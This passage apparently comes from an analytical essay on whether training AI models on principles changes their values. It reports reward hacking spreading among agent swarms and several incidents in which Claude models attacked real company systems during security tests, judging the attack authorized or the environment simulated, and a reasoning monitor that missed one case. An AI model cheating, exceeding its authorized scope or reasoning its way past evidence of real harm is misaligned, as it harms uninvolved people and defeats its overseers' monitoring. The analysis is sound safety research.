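Other agents can also affect how often an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate reached 94% when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A teammate's example doesn't make cheating more legitimate, so these agents' honesty when alone did not come from a firm objection to cheating. A low rate of cheating when an agent is alone therefore doesn't predict how it will behave in a team.

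### Missing reasons, misapplied reasons and mistaken beliefs

Which premise a failure bears on depends on what went wrong. The model may have failed to consider what mattered, considered it but misjudged what followed from it, or misunderstood its situation. The false police tip looks like a failure to consider what mattered, though Haiku 4.5 might also have mistaken the web page for an exercise.

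More serious incidents provide better evidence, because Anthropic investigated them by changing the transcripts and rerunning the models. They happened in security tests in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected, and the models attacked real systems. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It also found no sign that the models were hiding evidence or pursuing goals beyond the assigned task.

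Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Two of the models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, came after Opus 4.5, so they were presumably trained on principles. Their behavior is evidence against the strong form of the conclusion, that such training is enough.

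Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company. It assumed that the attack was allowed because it could reach the company from the test network and the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Authorization was therefore one of the reasons it acted on, as premise 3 requires, but it relied on poor evidence of authorization. In a properly isolated exercise, any system the model can reach probably is a permitted target. Here, a configuration error let it reach a company that was not. This failure bears mainly on premise 2, because people would endorse authorization as a reason, but the evidence for it also has to stay reliable.

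Mythos 5 at first seemed to have the right values and a mistaken view of its situation. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* recounts that the model considered whether its plan would be an attack if the internet were real, and wrote that this would be "not okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. If that belief was sincere, the incident would show only that an agent with good values can still do harm when it is wrong about the facts, a limit that Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge. It would not show that training had failed to change the model's values.

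Anthropic accepted this explanation in July and withdrew it in September, writing that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognize a real system when shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the transcript.

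These results bear on premise 3 because the model's stated reason, that nothing was real, had little influence on its actions. Supervising what the model wrote would not have helped much. Anthropic tried a monitor that checks models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, but the monitor missed this incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

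The incident also weakens premise 4. An X-ray network can mistake one hospital for another, but it has no task that depends on the answer. Mythos 5 could continue its task only if the systems were simulated, and it interpreted the evidence as showing that they were. An agent's goal can thus distort its view of the facts, which the classifier experiments could not have revealed.

Mythos 5 also behaved this way without the configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a similar security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. In both sets of tests, the model ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release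 models.

Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and newer models do better. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.
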